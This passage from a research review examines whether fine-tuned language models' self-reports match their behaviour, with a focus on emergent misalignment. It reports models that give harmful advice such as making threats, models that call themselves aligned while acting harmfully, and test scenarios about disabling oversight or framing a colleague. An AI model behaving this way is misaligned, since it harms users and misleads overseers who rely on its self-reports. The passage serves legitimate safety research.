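Shenoy and colleagues think such adapters draw out an ability the model already has. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-one adapter on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter on every layer, and adding one fixed vector raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the baseline. They used the same vector for every fine-tuned model, so the information about each model's particular behaviour had to come from the model itself. This is good evidence that the models were already close to being able to report their behaviour. However, a vector could also produce some correct reports by making the model guess common quirks, and Shenoy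 and colleagues report that their adapters often make models falsely claim behaviours from the adapters' training set.

Two models can also learn the same habit in ways that are not equally accessible to self-report. Kutsyk and Zieliński applied the adapter from Shenoy and colleagues to two models that both insert French phrases into their answers. With it, the model fine-tuned using a rank-16 adapter on all layers reported the habit on every question, but the model fine-tuned using a rank-64 adapter on the first 31 layers reported it on only 10%. Retraining the second model to include the missing layers didn't help.

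"Ready-made" also means only that the connection existed before this fine-tuning. An earlier stage of the chat model's training may have built it. Macar and colleagues found that the ability to detect an added concept arises this way. Before chat training, Gemma 3 27B reported detecting a concept in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been added. In the OLMo models, whose developers publish a version from each training stage, the ability to tell the difference appeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Nobody has shown that reports of a liking for risk have the same origin, but chat models have had plenty of training in describing themselves.

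The evidence therefore suggests that, for broad, simple traits such as risk, behaviour and self-report are connected before fine-tuning. It also suggests that the connection is weak or missing for many triggered behaviours and becomes stronger when training targets the report itself. Guo and colleagues provide the clearest case of training creating such a connection. But even when the connection exists before fine-tuning, behaviour and self-report could still use two computations that read the same representation, and the patching results so far come from a model that had been taught to explain itself.

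## What happens to "I am misaligned"?

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data can make it harmful in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, Vaugrante and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. When they asked it how to use intimidation in personal relationships, it recommended raising your voice and making threats. It also began to describe itself as harmful.

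Emergent misalignment is therefore a second case, after risk, in which a trait and a self-report appear together. Some studies have asked misaligned models about themselves, and others have removed directions from these models and counted their harmful answers. Nobody appears to have done both in the same experiment.

### Misaligning and realigning GPT-4.1

Vaugrante and colleagues used the full, mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1. They trained one copy of each on the wrong trivia answers and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Then they realigned every copy by training it further on the same kind of task with correct answers or secure code. With the three original models, this gave them 15 models to compare.

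To measure harmfulness, they used 320 prompts meant to provoke insults, stereotypes, dangerous advice and the like. Each model answered every prompt ten times. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), and only the worst rating for each prompt counted.

The researchers asked the model to assess itself on six pairs of opposites, such as harmless or harmful and honest or dishonest, in four formats. In the first three, the model chose one of two words, placed itself on a scale from 0 to 10, or rated how well a statement described it. In the fourth, the prompt stated a rule such as "harmless agents answer in French and harmful agents in German", and the researchers noted which language the model used.

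Both measures are on a scale from 0 to 1. In the self-ratings, each model rates how harmless or harmful it is. Each cell lists the values for the original, misaligned and realigned models, in that order.

| Training data and model | Harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, full | 0.07 → 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.64 → 0.00 |
| Trivia, mini | 0.08 → 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.26 |
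| Trivia, nano | 0.07 → 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.06 → 0.63 → 0.17 |
| Code, full | 0.07 → 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.08 |
| Code, mini | 0.08 → 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.31 |
| Code, nano | 0.07 → 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.06 → 0.27 → 0.31 |

Both measures rose in every model after the harmful training, and in most models both fell after realignment. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79 across the 15 models. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that asking a model about itself can give useful information about its safety, though they don't think it is enough for oversight.

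Much of this correlation comes from the large differences between original, misaligned and realigned models. Among the six realigned models alone, the scores in the table give a rank correlation of only about 0.4. The smaller trivia models explain much of the drop. After realignment, the nano model was as harmful as the mini model had been before realignment (0.60), but it rated its own harmfulness at 0.17, while the mini model had rated its own at 0.59. By contrast, the mini code model's harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.32 while its self-rating rose slightly.

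Counting only the worst of ten answers may explain part of the gap. If a model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, at least one of its ten answers will be harmful on about 65% of prompts. The model would look very harmful by this measure, but a self-report of "mostly harmless" would be accurate. Two models can also have the same worst-of-ten score even if one gives harmful answers far more often than the other.

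A model that answered the self-rating questions at random would score about 0.5 in every format. The misaligned code models averaged 0.36, so they may have lost their usual description of themselves without gaining a new one. Random answers can't explain the trivia models, which averaged 0.62, or the full trivia model's score of 0.89 on "helpful or unhelpful". But the trivia models had learned to give wrong answers, and "unhelpful" is the wrong answer for a model that starts out aligned. They might have answered these questions wrongly just as they did trivia, without assessing themselves.

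Even without these problems, the experiment could show only that harmfulness and self-assessment vary together. Vaugrante and colleagues measured the models' outputs but not their activations. Each round of training could change many things in the model at once, and a single pathway, two mechanisms that read one variable, and two independent changes would all produce the same rise and fall. Realignment doesn't distinguish these explanations, because the corrected data could reverse two independent changes as easily as one. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that the models may have learned to call themselves misaligned without introspection.

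### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) later found a much sharper separation in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, then showed each model 150 pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more. They measured harmfulness much as in the GPT-4.1 study.

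| Training data | Prompts with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |

Llama 3.1 70B showed the same division less sharply. The versions trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned description 76% to 95% of the time, while the other three chose the aligned one 86% to 99% of the time.

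A forced choice can miss a partial change in self-report. When the Qwen models rated their own misalignment from 0 to 1, the three that always chose the aligned description scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. A shared variable might have shifted them towards "misaligned", but not enough to change their choice. If this were the whole explanation, though, the security model must have shifted less than the medical one, even though it was at least as harmful. One variable with the same thresholds in every model can't easily produce that ordering. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen traits that lead to harmful answers without strengthening the traits that change self-report.

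They also computed a direction in the models' activations for each of the two outcomes. For harmful behaviour, they subtracted the average activation on harmless answers from the average on harmful ones, and they computed the self-assessment direction the same way. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every model, including those whose self-reports matched their behaviour, so the angle between them can't explain why only some models' reports match.

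The harmful-behaviour direction in the medical model had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 with those in the legal and security models, although these models described themselves in opposite ways. Similar changes in behaviour can apparently come with very different self-reports. But Weckauff and colleagues didn't add or remove any of these directions, so we don't know whether they cause the behaviour or the self-reports.

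Another of their tests seems to show that some models recognise their own harmful answers, but a model that always preferred harmful text, or always preferred harmless text, would produce the same pattern without recognising anything. Each model saw one of its own answers next to an alternative, one harmful and the other harmless, and said which it would be more likely to give. The model trained on financial advice chose 99% of its own most harmful answers. The insecure-code model chose 14% of its own most harmful answers and 97% of its least harmful ones.

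The insecure-code result also seems surprising given the rank-one experiments by Bozoukov and colleagues, in which a related Qwen coding model usually reported that its code was insecure. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, a model might be able to report that its code is insecure without concluding that it is misaligned.

### Removing a misalignment direction

Li and colleagues intervened on activations directly. They fine-tuned all the weights of Olmo 3.1 32B on bad medical advice, so no low-rank adapter guaranteed that one direction would carry the change. They extracted a misalignment direction from the difference between average activations and projected it out. This made misaligned answers rarer, but projecting out the direction from a copy trained on insecure code more than tripled their rate.

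The directions from different datasets often had little in common.

| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
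| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |

The dataset of unpopular tastes, which contains answers such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, has little to do with medicine. But its direction is closer to the direction for medical advice than the direction for the same advice written as Python functions is. The format of the training data therefore seems to matter at least as much as its subject. Training on code also produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than training on the same content in conversational form.

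Dataset format can't explain the split in self-report that Weckauff and colleagues found. Their legal and security datasets consisted of advice, like the medical one, but the models trained on them called themselves aligned.

The increase from removing the insecure-code direction is hard to interpret. The projection may have removed something that restrained harmful answers in the original model. The comparison also lacks two of the controls described earlier: removing a random direction, and removing the same directions from the original Olmo model.

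Models trained on similar datasets may share more of their internal mechanisms. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B separately on medical, financial and sports advice. In each model, they ranked the attention heads by how far each one moved the activations towards that model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Then, while each fine-tuned model was answering, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model.

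| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads from the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed as coherent as before, although the test covered only nine prompts. Some misalignment remained in every model, so other components must also contribute to it.

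Adding a direction can also be enough to produce the behaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports broad misalignment in models steered with the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Haseeb and Tahir asked their models to assess themselves, which is the most important measurement for the question of a shared mechanism. When the harmful answers became rarer, the models may have started to describe themselves as safer, or their self-descriptions may not have changed.

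### Training on a misaligned model's self-reports

So far, researchers have trained the behaviour and measured the self-report. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also did the reverse, training the self-report and measuring the behaviour. They first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the dataset of unpopular tastes, which raised its misalignment score from 0.03 to 0.49. The score is the average of four tests: a truthfulness benchmark, eight open-ended questions, a scenario in which the model could disable oversight, and one in which it could frame a colleague.

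They then asked the misaligned model questions about itself and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on its answers. The copy became slightly more misaligned than the model that wrote the answers. The increase was in the two scenarios about taking action, and the copy scored lower than the first model on the other two tests. Training on self-reports from the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect, so questions about the self aren't enough to cause misalignment.

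Several causal structures fit this result, so it is weaker evidence that self-report and behaviour are connected than it looks. If one variable controls both, training the report will change the behaviour. The behaviour also changes in the version of the toy model where the choice depends on u + w and the self-report depends only on w. Training on self-reports pushes the activations along w, which changes the choice even though the two computations are separate. The result would count only against a model in which behaviour doesn't depend on w at all.

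The self-reports may also act as ordinary harmful training data, since a model that learns to describe itself in a misaligned way is learning to write misaligned text, which is how emergent misalignment usually starts. Tagade and colleagues also raise the possibility of subliminal learning, where one model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even when the text has no visible connection with the trait. They could test this by training a fresh copy on the misaligned model's answers about neutral subjects. If that copy also became misaligned, the content of the self-reports would matter less than which model wrote them.

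Self-reports can also protect a model against misalignment. Tagade and colleagues added self-reports to the dataset of unpopular tastes, at proportions from 1% to a third of the combined data. This reduced misalignment more than adding ordinary instruction data did, so dilution of the harmful examples alone can't explain the effect. It also worked better than inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts tell the model to act as an evil assistant so that it associates the bad behaviour with that instruction. When they combined the two methods, the model also learned fewer of the unpopular tastes, so some of the protection may come from learning less overall.

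The mechanism behind the protective effect is just as unclear. Having the model practise its usual self-description might keep a variable shared by its behaviour and self-description from changing. It might also strengthen the model's ordinary assistant behaviour and its self-description through separate computations.

In another experiment, Tagade and colleagues interfered with self-knowledge without using statements about the model's character. They showed a model two summaries of a news article, one of them its own, and trained it to say which it had written. When they assigned the labels at random, misalignment increased in Qwen2.5 32B and in ByteDance's Seed-OSS 36B, whether this training came before or after the harmful training. They did not also train the models on random labels for an unrelated task, which makes it harder to attribute the increase to a confused identity.

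With correct labels, the same exercise often gave some protection when it came before the harmful training. When it came afterwards, it lowered the misaligned GPT-4.1's average score from 0.49 to nearly normal. Training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions worked about as well, and all four kinds of data gave scores between 0.05 and 0.08. Reversing the misalignment therefore didn't require training the model on anything about itself.

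### Fragmented identities

A misaligned model may not have a stable self-description to report. Tagade and colleagues asked each of their models "Who are you?" 100 times, checked whether the answers named the right model or developer, and grouped the answers by similarity of meaning. The original models gave one or two kinds of answer, while most of the misaligned models gave many, sometimes dozens, and often got their identity wrong.

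GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception. It identified itself correctly and consistently until the researchers told it to respond as a Python string, which made its identity unstable too. It had also lost much of its ability to pick out its own summaries. Mixing in self-reports and other interventions on self-knowledge protected this model less than they protected the one trained on unpopular tastes.

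Tagade and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment breaks down the aligned character rather than installing a coherent evil one. Similarly, Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found that when models answered questionnaires as particular characters, harmful fine-tuning made their answers more extreme and less consistent when repeated as the same character. Li and colleagues also argue against an evil character. In their fine-tuned models, answers tended to be more harmful when the original model represented the prompt as closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that they had only instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern.

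If the aligned character breaks down, behaviour and self-report could change together because both depended on it. "I am misaligned" would then be one of many things the model might say once its usual answer became less likely. This fits the self-ratings of the GPT-4.1 code models, which moved towards the middle of the scale.

It doesn't fit the Qwen models trained on financial and medical advice nearly as well. Tagade and colleagues trained the same base model on the same two types of data, and most of their models were confused about who they were. But when Weckauff and colleagues asked such models which AI system they resembled, the models chose the misaligned one almost every time. A model that answers inconsistently about its name can apparently still answer very consistently about its values, so "Who are you?" is a poor substitute for asking about the trait itself.

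### How fragile the effects are

Small details of the training data can change these results. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, using either a rank-one adapter or rank-32 adapters. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and a second round of risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Any study that realigns a model to see whether its self-report recovers also needs to control for answer length.

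Their rank-one adapter also provides a warning about reading mechanisms from weights. Earlier work had reported that the adapter's vectors turn sharply at about the time when misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues measured turning by comparing the vector v_t at training step t with its values five steps earlier and later:

cos(v_(t−5) − v_t, v_(t+5) − v_t)

This measure is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it reverses. The vector turned sharply near step 200, but misaligned answers did not rise at that point. In later rounds of training it turned many times, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. A change in an adapter's direction is therefore not a reliable sign that the behaviour has changed, and there is even less reason to treat it as a sign that the self-report has changed.

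Answers also depend heavily on how a question is worded. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, which left their meaning unchanged. Across 200 such variations, the harmfulness of the answers to a question varied by 51.5 to 74.1 points out of 100 on average, depending on the model. Questions about the model itself could be just as sensitive, so a model's self-report could match its behaviour under one wording but not another. Vaugrante and colleagues reduced this risk by using at least ten paraphrases in most of their formats.

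### A harder test than "I am risk-seeking"

Chat models describe themselves as helpful and harmless by default, and as Kutsyk and Zieliński point out, a single behaviour direction is unlikely to override this. The default is strong in the original GPT-4.1 models, which rated their own harmfulness between 0.00 and 0.06 and, when forced to choose between harmless and harmful courses of action, never chose the harmful one.

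Developers have much less reason to train a model to deny that it likes risk than to deny that it is misaligned. Its answer about risk therefore probably starts closer to flipping, and the same internal change could flip that answer without flipping its answer about misalignment. So a misaligned model that calls itself aligned is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, unless its score gap or its ratings also stay the same. The models trained on legal and security advice are more informative than most because other models that were no more harmful did call themselves misaligned.

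Misalignment can also interfere with the reporting. A model's dishonesty may lead it to deny being harmful, and a model that has learned to give wrong answers may call itself harmful for that reason alone. A preference for risk doesn't obviously affect whether a model answers truthfully. "Misaligned" also covers many kinds of behavior, and the directions underlying them differ between datasets. The risk experiments instead compare a model's choices between gambles with its answers to questions about the same preference.

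Risk is therefore the better trait for testing whether one direction works through one mechanism or two, while misalignment is more useful for testing whether a link between behaviour and self-report survives earlier training that taught the model to describe itself in the opposite way. In the Qwen models, whether the link survived depended on the dataset.
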